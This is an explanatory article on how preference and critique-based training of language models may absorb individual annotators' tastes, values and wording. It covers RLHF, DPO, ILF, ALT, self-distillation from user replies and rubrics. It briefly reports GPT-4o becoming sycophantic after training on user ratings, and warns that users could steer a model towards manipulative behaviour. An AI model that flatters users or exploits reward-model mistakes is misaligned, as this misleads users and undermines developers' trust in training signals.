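# Should AI Models Learn the Idiosyncrasies of Individual Feedback Givers?

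## What does a feedback giver add besides a judgement of quality?

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn first from large collections of text and then from people's reactions to what they produce. A reaction may be a comparison, in which a person picks the better of two outputs without giving reasons, or a critique, a few words or sentences about a single output. A feedback giver is anyone whose reactions are used in training, whether a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user. A critic is a feedback giver who writes critiques.

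Developers collect these reactions to find out how good the output was, but the reactions also reflect the person's tastes, convictions, phrasing habits and interpretation of the task. An invented example helps to tell these apart.

### Three critiques of one summary

A town library posts a notice. At its meeting on 14 March the board voted to close the Elm Street branch on Sundays from June, which will save about $40,000 a year. Some sixty residents came, and several objected. A model summarises the notice:

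> The library board voted on 4 March to close the Elm Street branch on Sundays, starting in June. The change should save about $40,000 a year. Around sixty residents attended the meeting, and several objected.

Three critics respond:

- Ruth: "Too long, and the date is wrong. It was the 14th."
- Owen: "The vote took place on 14 March, not 4 March. I also found this rather cold, considering that people are losing their Sunday library."
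- Ines: "wrong date!! and where's the opinion? a summary should tell me if this is a good idea"

Shared quality is the part of a judgement that a specified group of feedback givers has in common. The wrong date in the summary is a matter of shared quality because anyone who checks the summary against the notice will find the error, and nobody would want to keep it.

Ruth's complaint about length is a matter of taste. Writing three sentences isn't a mistake, and another reader might be glad to learn that residents objected, which a shorter version would probably leave out. Owen's complaint is harder to classify from one critique. He may simply enjoy warm prose, or he may believe that anyone writing about a lost public service owes something to the people losing it. If he believes that, he is expressing a value and would object to the summary's coldness however well it read.

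Ines reads the task differently. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) gave people instructions for judging summaries of Reddit posts. Under these instructions, a summary that adds anything absent from the post is inaccurate, so the one Ines wants would fail. The instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the earlier items, but told annotators that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one against another, so Ruth and Owen could both follow them faithfully and still disagree. Vaguer criteria leave more room for disagreement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

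Critics also differ in wording, whatever they think of the output. Ines skips capitals and doubles her exclamation marks, while Owen writes full sentences. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) used the language model Llama 3.2 to profile individual annotators who scored whether two questions were paraphrases of each other. The profiles cover each person's criteria, use of evidence, style of explanation and tendency to give high or low scores. One profile shows how easily a model can mistake a correct judgement for a personal quirk. In it, Llama ascribes a "strong bias" to an annotator for giving high scores to questions that were in fact paraphrases.

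Some of a critic's feedback is random error, which the same critic would not repeat on a second reading. Ruth may have typed "too long" at the end of a tiring afternoon and have no objection to the same three sentences the next morning. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. When they had first found one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again 58.6% of the time. Random error does not count as idiosyncrasy, which means a lasting difference between one feedback giver and the others in taste, values, reading of the task or wording.

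### The split as a formula

The example fits into one line:

$$r_i(x,y) = q(x,y) + d_i(x,y) + \text{error}$$

Here $x$ is the input (the notice, with the request to summarise it), $y$ is an output (the summary), and $r_i(x,y)$ is the rating given by feedback giver $i$. Shared quality, $q(x,y)$, has no subscript because it is the same for the whole population. The difference between this person's lasting view of the output and the shared one is $d_i(x,y)$; for Ruth it is negative when a summary runs to three sentences and positive when it is clipped. The error is the part of the rating that would change if the same person rated the same output again.

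Psychologists split ratings of faces and voices in much the same way. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* separates how much some voices please listeners in general from how much particular listeners favour particular voices, and treats the unsystematic remainder as error. It has another component for listeners who give high or low ratings overall, but does not count it as idiosyncratic, since these listeners may only be using the scale differently.

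Separating $d_i$ from error requires repeated ratings. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated unfamiliar faces twice. For gender, each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79, so nearly everything stable in the judgement was shared. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 within a person and 0.37 between people. The gap between 0.62 and 0.37 comes from lasting private taste, and the gap between 0.62 and 1 comes from inconsistency.

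The value of $q$ depends on who is in the population. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes the shared component as what the raters in the sample have in common, so if all of them find smiling faces more attractive, smiling becomes part of it. Among newspaper columnists, Ines's wish for an opinion might well be part of $q$. What raters share also may not be correct. Ghafouri and colleagues review old findings that the order of presentation and the framing of a question shift people's choices, and an effect that shifts everyone's choices in the same direction will look exactly like agreement about quality.

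The formula describes a score, so it covers the feedback giver's taste, values and reading of the task but leaves out wording, which only written feedback has. A model that learns from the text of critiques is exposed to all four.

### From judgements to training

Most training on human feedback uses comparisons, and the dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, annotators rank outputs by some criterion. If several people have judged the same output, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate any given output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings.

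Developers usually build the reward model out of a language model, swapping the final layer, which predicts words, for one that gives a single number. Since annotators supply choices and no numbers, something has to connect the two, and that is normally the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number $z$ into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time, while an output that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

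Only differences between scores matter here, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. Add ten points to every score and no prediction changes. A critic who is harsh about everything therefore leaves no trace in comparisons, and $d_i$ counts only where it favours one output over the other:

$$r_i(y_1) - r_i(y_2) = \big[q(y_1) - q(y_2)\big] + \big[d_i(y_1) - d_i(y_2)\big]$$

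(The sigmoid replaces the error term in this line. Because of error, the higher-scoring output wins only most of the time.) Suppose $y_1$ is a three-sentence summary with the right date, $y_2$ is a single sentence with the wrong one, and the right date gives $y_1$ a lead of 2. Owen, who doesn't care about length, picks $y_1$ 88% of the time. If brevity is worth 1 to Ruth, she picks $y_1$ 73% of the time. If brevity is worth 3 to her, she picks $y_2$, despite its wrong date, 73% of the time.

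The reward $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula has no subscript for the annotator, so standard training fits Ruth's choices and Owen's together, as if one person had made them all. Liu and colleagues note that this assumes all annotators share one underlying preference. That assumption conflicts with how often annotators disagree. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), an annotator sided with the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases.

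In the reinforcement learning step the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A penalty holds the language model close to its starting point, partly to stop it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter route that dispenses with the separate reward model. It takes the pairs that annotators compared and raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. The place of the reward goes to

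$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a constant. An output thus scores well to the extent that it has become more probable than it was at the start. DPO rests on the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it too has one preference for everybody.

### Why ask for reasons?

If the three critics compare the three-sentence summary with a one-sentence version that has the correct date, all three may well choose the shorter one. Their choice doesn't show whether they preferred it for its date or its length, and a reward model fitted to many such choices could end up rewarding brevity. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference label as a single bit of information. A critique can locate the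 error, name the requirement that the output broke, or supply the fix, and "It was the 14th" comes close to doing all three.

There is some evidence that the extra information is worth having. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves that in certain environments learning from language can be exponentially more efficient than learning from reward alone. In the experiments of *LILO* (2025), a method for finding the option that a decision-maker likes best, one statement in ordinary language could outperform as many as 8 to 16 comparisons. But critiques took Scheurer and colleagues' annotators about three times as long as comparisons (182.5 seconds against 61.5). Critiques would still be the better use of annotators' time if each were worth 8 to 16 comparisons, but *LILO* deals with optimisation problems, and the ratio could be quite different for training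 a language model on prose.

One problem with written critiques is that they can mix personal preferences, such as "too long", with factual corrections, such as "the date is wrong". If Ruth compares two summaries of equal length, her choice can't reveal her taste for brevity. In a critique, she can mention it even if nobody has shown her a shorter summary. She also decides what is worth mentioning, and that decision is partly personal.

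Instructions can limit what feedback givers add. Scheurer and colleagues asked for only the most important shortcoming, described as briefly as possible. Under that instruction, Ruth and Owen would probably have mentioned only the date, though Ines might have mentioned the missing opinion instead.

Even so, Scheurer and colleagues ran into a practical problem when they hired 31 annotators to write critiques. In an earlier project, the researchers had written the critiques themselves and could pick out good refinements (new versions written to answer a critique) by measuring how closely each one resembled the critique's text. With the annotators' critiques, the same measure did no better than picking at random. They attributed this to the greater diversity of the feedback. That seems plausible, but the earlier instructions had also told critics to state how to improve the summary, so the change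 of instructions may explain part of it.

Some training methods directly teach the model about the critic. One of the two methods that Song and colleagues propose trains the model to predict the critique, which they describe as modelling the feedback provider. A model that predicts Ruth's critiques well has to predict that she will ask for fewer words.

### A model for everyone, or one's own assistant

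Whether that is a fault depends on whose model the critique is going to change.

Suppose first that a company pays Ruth to help train a model for everyone. The company hired her to make corrections like the one to the date, but her taste for brevity would affect a great many users who never asked for it. Ines's odd idea of a summary calls for clearer instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue more generally that personalisation may suit real differences in values, but that developers should repair the question where annotators have understood it differently. Asking Ines the same question again would not reveal the problem, because she would ask for an opinion every time. Coyne adds that developers seldom make explicit what role their annotators have. Ruth's own taste has some claim to count if she represents the public, but it is irrelevant if she is standing in for the designers.

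If Ruth is a user shaping her own assistant, "too long" may be the most useful thing she writes. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes two ways to shape an assistant, custom instructions and memory, and OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* gives the example of someone who likes meeting notes with headlines, bullets and the action items at the bottom. Even Ines is right in a sense, because she wants an opinion in her summaries, whatever other people mean by a summary. The date matters as much as before, and so does random error. An assistant that treated one remark made when tired as a standing preference would shorten every later answer.

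The same rating can belong to either case. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to train the model they all share, and also announces more personalisation features. A model update in April 2025 added a reward signal based on those ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts support. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer is reacting to one conversation, but once the rating enters a reward signal for the shared model, it also affects the tone of other users' conversations.

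## How does a written critique change a model?

A developer can add a thumbs-up to a reward signal almost unchanged, because it is already close to a number. Training makes particular words more or less probable, so someone has to decide how a written critique such as "too long, and the date is wrong" should change those probabilities. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges the methods by how much of the critique they preserve, from those that keep its full text during training to those that reduce a judgement to a single score.

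A critic may still influence a model after the text of her critique is discarded. Ruth's comparisons, for example, could reflect her taste for brevity even if they contain none of her words. So for each method, it is worth tracing where a critic's taste, values, reading of the task or wording can enter, and whether a later step could remove them.

### Imitating a rewritten output

In imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), a model rewrites an output to answer a critique, and the developer trains on the rewrite. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, first tried this on summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 critiques of their own. A year later Scheurer and colleagues scaled it up to 5,000 posts with critiques from hired annotators. Applied to the library notice, the later version would go like this:

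1. A model summarises the notice.
2. Ruth reads the notice and the summary and writes her critique.
3. The model receives the notice, the summary and the critique, and writes five refinements.
4. The model scores each refinement, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.
5. The developer fine-tunes a model on the notice paired with that refinement, so that the refinement becomes a more probable response to the notice alone.

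The developer can then collect critiques of the new model's summaries and go round again.

Ruth first influences the model in step 2, when she chooses what to mention. Of the critiques that Scheurer and colleagues collected, 77% were about coverage (whether the summary had the important information), 16% about accuracy and 5% about coherence. People can reasonably differ over what a short summary must include, so most of this feedback left some room for the critic's own view.

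In step 3 the model could check the date against the notice in its prompt, but it has nothing to check "too long" against. Its instructions are to write an excellent summary that incorporates the feedback and improves on the old one, as if incorporating feedback always improved a summary.

The selection in step 4 makes the same assumption, and here it shows up in the mathematics. ILF starts from a score $R(x_1 \mid c)$ for the quality of a summary $x_1$ of a text $c$, and aims for a model that produces summaries with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours the best ones. Nobody has that score. Scheurer and colleagues replace it with $R(x_1 \mid x_0, f, c)$, which also takes in the original summary $x_0$ and the critique $f$. Their reasoning is that quality doesn't depend on the draft or the critique but is easier to assess with both in hand.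 In practice they ask the model, in five differently worded prompts, whether the new summary incorporates the feedback, and average the results of

$$R = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

A refinement can incorporate feedback without being better. One that incorporates Ruth's remark about the date is also better. But Ines wanted an opinion, and a refinement that called the Sunday closure "a sensible saving" would incorporate her critique very well while failing the annotators' standard of accuracy.

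There is some evidence that the difference matters. Scheurer and colleagues had people rank refinements and checked how often each way of selecting beat a random pick. Selecting for incorporated feedback won 56.0% of the time. Taking the longest refinement won 65.0%, and taking the favourite of a reward model trained on comparisons won 63.3%. The standard errors are about three points, so the gaps aren't decisive, but asking about compliance was hardly the best way to find the summaries people liked. (Length probably did well because so many of the original summaries lacked something. Ruth would presumably have ranked them differently.)

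The training pair in step 5 contains only the notice and the refinement, so it doesn't record the critique, who asked for the changes, or why. Most of Ruth's wording is lost, but the model still picks up her taste, because many such pairs teach it that a summary is one sentence long. If she is a paid annotator working on a model for everyone, no later step can separate her preference from a correction. If the model is her own assistant and all the critiques are hers, the same step gives her the summaries she wants.

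Scheurer and colleagues tested only the shared case. People ranked summaries of 698 new posts, and the researchers counted how often each model's summary ranked above one by a human annotator. Summaries from GPT-3 fine-tuned on 5,000 refinements did so 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the annotators' own ideal summaries and 22.5% for the model that had written the first drafts.

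The best result came from combining critiques with comparisons. The ILF model wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons picked one. Its picks beat the human-written summaries 50.8% of the time. ILF alone scored 36.0% in this evaluation (the 31.3% figure comes from a separate one), so the reward model added about 15 points. When the reward model instead chose among summaries from the first-draft model, which had not learned from the critiques, its picks won 45.1% of the time. Comparisons therefore accounted for much of the improvement, and critiques added about 6 points.

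Evaluators also found that the selected refinements addressed the critique's main point less often than one might expect: 57.4% of the time, against 49.6% for refinements picked at random. When the model improved a summary without seeing the critique, it still addressed the main point 30.8% of the time, so the critique and the selection together account for a little under half of the 57.4%. The annotators' ideal summaries covered the point 74.0% of the time, but the same annotator wrote both the critique and the ideal summary for each post, so that figure partly measures how consistent annotators are with themselves.

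### Keeping the critique in the training data

ILF uses the critique to produce a better output and then drops it. ALT, short for "alignment with textual feedback", trains on the critique as well. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, have a model write several outputs for each input, attach a piece of feedback to each one, and train the model to produce the output when it sees the input and the feedback together. The main part of the training loss is

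$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x, f)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $f$ the feedback. Other terms can keep the model close to its starting point and its outputs varied.

Bad outputs are useful here because they teach the model what kind of summary tends to get the feedback "too long". To get a good summary, the developer puts the desired feedback, such as "Excellent", before the request. The model writes new outputs from this prompt, receives feedback on them, and trains again.

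The feedback in these experiments came from machines. For summaries of Reddit posts, Abadal Lloret and colleagues converted the scores of an existing reward model into five words, from "Excellent" down to "Horrible". With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model won 50% of comparisons against a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It was trained on about 19,000 prompts, compared with 116,000 for the PPO model. Quark, a similar method that marks the five levels with invented symbols, won only 36%. The words evidently helped, presumably because the model had already learned what "excellent" means.

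Freer feedback worked much worse. Abadal Lloret and colleagues had GPT-3.5 comment on each summary in up to ten words, such as "Lacks coverage depth but coherent and accurate." After six rounds of training, the model won 51% of comparisons against the version it had started from and 33% against a model trained with PPO. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, and the researchers suspect that this inconsistency caused the poor results.

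This is weak evidence about human critics, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and contradicting oneself about the same summary is random error, not idiosyncrasy. But the formula suggests how lasting differences between critics could make critiques less informative. If Ruth calls two-sentence summaries too long and Owen objects only at ten sentences, "too long" will appear beside both kinds of summary, and the model will learn less about either from the phrase.

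A model may also learn a critic's preferences through their wording. Training favours any feature of $f$ that helps to predict $y$, which may include a critic's habits of phrasing. Suppose Ines writes "great!!" under summaries that contain an opinion, and nobody else doubles their exclamation marks. Putting "great!!" in front of a request could then produce a summary to Ines's taste. She would welcome this in her own assistant, but the developer of a shared model who chose "great!!" as an encouraging phrase would have selected her preferences by accident. The ALT experiments can't show whether this happens, because each one had a single source of feedback. Abadal Lloret and colleagues suggest that future versions could use several target phrases to serve users with different preferences.

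Methods that keep the whole critique also risk teaching models to follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones, as Tayal and colleagues point out. If Ruth had misread the notice and insisted on 24 March, a model trained to follow critiques might well have complied.

### Learning from a user's reply

Chat assistant users often write critiques without being asked, in replies such as "shorter, please" or "that's not what I meant". Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on these replies directly, without refinements, a selector or a reward model. Their method depends on the model's ability to understand a critique. Scheurer and colleagues had found that ability only in 175-billion-parameter models, and even those removed exactly the right offensive words from a sentence less than 40% of the time. Kleine Buening and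 colleagues could rely on it in models with four to eight billion parameters.

A user sends a request $x$, the model answers $y$, and the user replies $o$. The training program then gives the model the same request again, this time with the reply included as a "future user message" that should guide the answer. The model writes nothing new. It only computes how probable each token of its old answer (a token is a word or part of one) would have been if it had known what the user was going to say. The training signal for token $y_i$, which Kleine Buening and colleagues call its advantage, is

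$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. The technique is a form of self-distillation, because the model learns to do without the reply what it would have done with it.

An invented case shows what this does to a critique that mixes taste with fact. A user asks for an email telling a neighbour about the library vote. The model opens with "Dear" and puts the vote on 4 March. The user replies: "Too formal, and it was the 14th." Suppose that "Dear" had a probability of 0.20 before the reply and 0.05 after it, while the "4" in the date fell from 0.60 to 0.03. Then

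$$A_{\text{Dear}} = \log \frac{0.05}{0.20} = -1.39 \qquad\qquad A_{4} = \log \frac{0.03}{0.60} = -3.00$$

Both advantages are negative, so training makes both tokens less probable, and the update doesn't distinguish the correction of taste from the correction of fact. The date's advantage is larger in magnitude only because the reply changed the model's prediction more. If the user had written "NEVER start an email with Dear" and the probability of "Dear" had dropped to 0.002, its advantage would have been −4.61, larger in magnitude than the date's.

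Even with the original figures, the two corrections are nearly equal in size. A model computes each token's probability from a raw score, and the correction to that score is the advantage multiplied by one minus the token's current probability. The result is −1.11 for "Dear" and −1.20 for the date.

Both changes are welcome if this is the user's own assistant. In a shared model, someone else's email to a bank also becomes slightly less likely to begin with "Dear". Kleine Buening and colleagues show the opposite case, in which a user asks for a more formal version of a work email and the tokens "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" get large negative advantages. They say the model will therefore write more formally when the user needs help with work emails.

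User replies that have nothing to do with the model's answer do little harm. When a user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27\*4?", the advantages stayed close to zero throughout.

### Whose reward does the method maximise?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer an informal proposition about what their method is doing, based on two idealised assumptions. One is that users choose their replies partly by how rewarding each reply is to them, given the answer they have just read:

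$$p(o \mid x,y) \propto p(o \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y,o)\big)$$

The other is that a model which sees the reply revises its view of the possible answers exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes:

$$\pi(y \mid x,o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,p(o \mid x,y)$$

By the Bayesian assumption, the log-ratio for a whole answer equals $\log p(o \mid x,y) - \log p(o \mid x)$. The assumption about users turns this into a reward minus a normalising term. Averaged over the replies the user might send, the result is

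$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x,o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ belongs to the particular user who replied, so it is $r_i$, the sum of shared quality $q$ and that user's own difference $d_i$. The method optimizes for this sum, so when it works perfectly, the model learns the user's idiosyncrasies along with the shared quality.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call the assumptions strong, and "maximises the user's reward" also overstates the result. The normalising term $Z$ depends on the answer too, so subtracting $\log Z$ can change which answer scores highest. If one answer pleases the user more than another but draws exactly the same replies, the extra reward cancels against $\log Z$ and the model learns nothing from it. The method's only evidence is the reply, so it can learn very little from a contented user who always types "ok".

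### How the wording of a reply gets in

The proposition treats a reply as evidence of what the user wants, but the reply's phrasing can also affect the advantages. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with the same kind of signal and varied what they showed it in hindsight. When they showed it a correct solution by a stronger model, almost every token of the small model's own working got a negative advantage, even where the working was right, because the other solution used different steps and words. Kara and Ersoy describe this as error correction mixed with "stylistic disagreement".

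They then had an AI critic copy the correct steps word for word and rewrite only the faulty ones. The negative advantages now clustered around the mistake. Averaged over twelve attempts per problem, accuracy was 35.8% with this kind of critique, 30.6% with the full solution and 19.7% with a reward based only on whether the final answer was right. The exact gaps are not very reliable, because the test had just 30 problems and the researchers took each method's best result from several points in training. The plots of individual tokens are more informative because they show the mechanism.

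Something similar may well happen with prose. Owen, who likes full sentences, might respond to a bad summary by rewriting all of it. Training could then penalize every phrase he changed, even those that had nothing wrong with them. A critique that only corrected the date, such as "It was the 14th," would leave most of the summary alone.

### What real and simulated users taught the model

For the shared case, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 real conversations with about 50,000 user replies. The conversations came from WildFeedback, which consists of the roughly 3% of conversations in the WildChat collection where users complained, corrected the model or asked for a revision. As a check, they trained one model on the same number of random WildChat conversations.

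| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| After selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| After random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| After selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

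In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, another language model judges the answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and MMLU-Pro has exam questions. The larger Qwen model improved a little on every test when it trained on the selected conversations. The smaller one gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on ArenaHard's hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, mostly improved by less than two points.

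The users' replies seem to have caused these gains. When Kleine Buening and colleagues instead trained the smaller Qwen model to imitate the answers in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. So real users' replies contain enough information about what people generally consider good to improve a model for everyone, at least slightly. But a benchmark with one judge for all answers can't show whether the model also picked up tastes particular to WildChat users.

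Self-distillation may also leave some information in feedback unused. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn from the results of their actions, reports only modest gains from self-distillation. It argues for also training the model to predict the feedback, much as Song and colleagues train a model to predict critiques.

Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test the case of a personal assistant. A language model played a user who likes concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. It replied to summaries by the smaller Qwen model, which trained on the replies as they came in. By this user's standards, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. The trained model also matched, and sometimes beat, the original model with the user's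 preferences stated in its prompt.

In another run, the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, for instance from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model soon changed its style to match. When they introduced three compatible preferences one at a time, for 500 interactions each, the larger Qwen model learned the later ones without losing the earlier ones.

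The model absorbed a taste impressively quickly, but the test conditions were about as favourable as possible. The simulated user commented only on the preferences in its profile. The judge used the same profile, with instructions to consider style, tone, formatting, length and complexity and to ignore factual correctness, so a summary with the wrong date could win as easily as one with the right one. Real users have less tidy preferences and, like Ruth, mix them with corrections.

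The speed also creates a risk. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour over time, because the method doesn't distinguish well-meant replies from hostile ones.

### Turning critiques into scoring criteria

A developer can also turn critiques into a rubric, a list of criteria that a model scores one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

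$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the output's score on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. Ruth's critique would become two criteria, "the date matches the notice" and "the summary is one sentence long". If the date has a weight of 2 and the length a weight of 1, a three-sentence summary with the right date scores 2 and a one-sentence summary with the wrong date scores 1. If the weights were swapped, the summary with the wrong date would score higher. Whoever sets the weights decides how much Ruth's taste counts and can see how much that is, which nobody can do by looking at a token's advantage.

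A critique can also affect how other examples are judged. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a method that draws reusable criteria from human critiques and applies them to examples for which annotators gave only a preference. The method improved results on seven benchmarks for reward models. Reusing criteria this way could also apply one annotator's complaint about length to thousands of outputs that the annotator never saw.

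Some criteria may also be easier for models to satisfy than others. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on rubric scores for prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. The model's average score on 81 separate prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten points in training. It improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, but it still failed some for content and facts. With Ruth's two criteria, such a model might well learn to be brief before it learned to get the date right.

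## Do models learn the critic instead of the quality?

If a model learned brevity from Ruth before it learned to get the date right, it would have picked up her taste faster than her judgement. There are three separate questions here. One is whether a critic's text contains enough of her habits for a model to recognise her. Another is whether a developer can train a model to imitate her. The third is whether critics' habits spread into a model meant for everyone, even though nobody wanted them there. That last possibility matters most to a company that pays annotators, but it has the weakest evidence.

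### Recognising a writer

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied crowdworkers who wrote test questions for language models. Like critics, these crowdworkers wrote free text, which contains its writer's habits. For instance, someone who always makes the right answer the longest gives a model a shortcut that works only on that person's questions.

The researchers used three datasets. For OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, and for CommonsenseQA, 132 people wrote 11,096 questions about everyday knowledge. For MNLI, 380 people wrote about 400,000 sentences, and the model has to say whether each one follows from a given sentence, contradicts it or does neither.

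Geva and colleagues added a code identifying the writer to each question. With the codes, BERT, a language model of the time, answered 56.4% of the OpenBookQA questions correctly, up from 52.2%. On MNLI its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5%. On CommonsenseQA the gain of 1.7 points could be chance. The code identifies only the writer, so the extra accuracy had to come from regularities in that person's questions. BERT could also identify the writer from the text alone. For the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers it reached F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 means no misses and no false identifications. On MNLI its scores stayed below 0.5.

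A shared model also has to work for people whose text it has never seen. To test this, the researchers held back everything written by five less productive writers, trained BERT on the rest, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. They repeated this for five groups of writers in each dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for every group. On MNLI, the difference ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

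Lower accuracy on a new writer might only mean that this writer sets harder questions. To find out, Geva and colleagues held back one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10%, 20% and 30% of that writer's questions from the test set into the training set, removing as many other questions to keep its size the same. If the questions were simply hard, a few examples shouldn't help much with the rest. If BERT lacked practice with the writer's habits, they should. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all the writers. On MNLI it hardly moved, so the gaps there probably did come from difficulty. (The control doesn't separate phrasing from favourite topics, because the moved questions reveal both.)

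Geva and colleagues think the difference may arise because MNLI is larger and its examples are spread more evenly among writers. One person had written 24% of the OpenBookQA questions, so learning that person's habits helped. By the same reasoning, a model for everyone should be less likely to learn any one critic's quirks when thousands of critics contribute than when a few dozen do. The parallel with critiques is closest for ALT, which, unlike ILF, keeps the critic's phrasing in the training data.

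### Training a model to imitate one person

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* deals with text much closer to critiques. In each of its two datasets, four annotators judged the same pairs of sentences and explained their judgements in their own words. One dataset uses the same task as MNLI, and the other uses the paraphrase task, in which annotators scored how close two questions are in meaning. Since all four worked on the same items, one person's explanations can't look distinctive merely because they had different sentences to explain.

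The researchers turned each judgement and its explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. An embedding mostly reflects what the text is about, so they subtracted the part that pointed in the same direction as the embedding of the sentences being judged. On the MNLI-style task, a classifier given the remainder for one explanation identified the right annotator 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average over fifty explanations by one person, it was right 96.4% of the time.

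A simple model shows why averaging helps so much. Suppose the embedding of person $i$'s explanation of item $k$ is $h_i + c_{ik}$, where $h_i$ is the person's habit and $c_{ik}$ is everything that varies from item to item. The average of $m$ explanations is

$$h_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} c_{ik}$$

Averaging $m$ explanations from one critic leaves the critic's habit at its full size. The rest partly cancels, and if it varies independently, it shrinks to about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of its former size, or about a seventh for fifty explanations. A single "too long" from Ruth could be a fair comment on a long summary, but fifty of them, on summaries of all lengths, would be good evidence that she habitually calls summaries too long.

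The classifier didn't depend on surface features such as punctuation and sentence length. It still identified 98% of the averaged explanations after the researchers removed everything that twenty such features could predict. However, the embeddings also include the judgement itself, and some annotators chose "neutral" more often than others.

Next the researchers had small Qwen and Llama models judge and explain new items as a particular annotator would. They averaged the outputs in groups of twenty, and a classifier that had learned from the human annotations estimated the probability that each group came from the intended person. On the MNLI-style task the average probabilities were:

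| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the person's ID only | 0.239 | 0.258 |
| Prompt with a profile and 50 examples | 0.494 | 0.260 |
| One model fine-tuned on all four people, with IDs | 0.312 | 0.256 |
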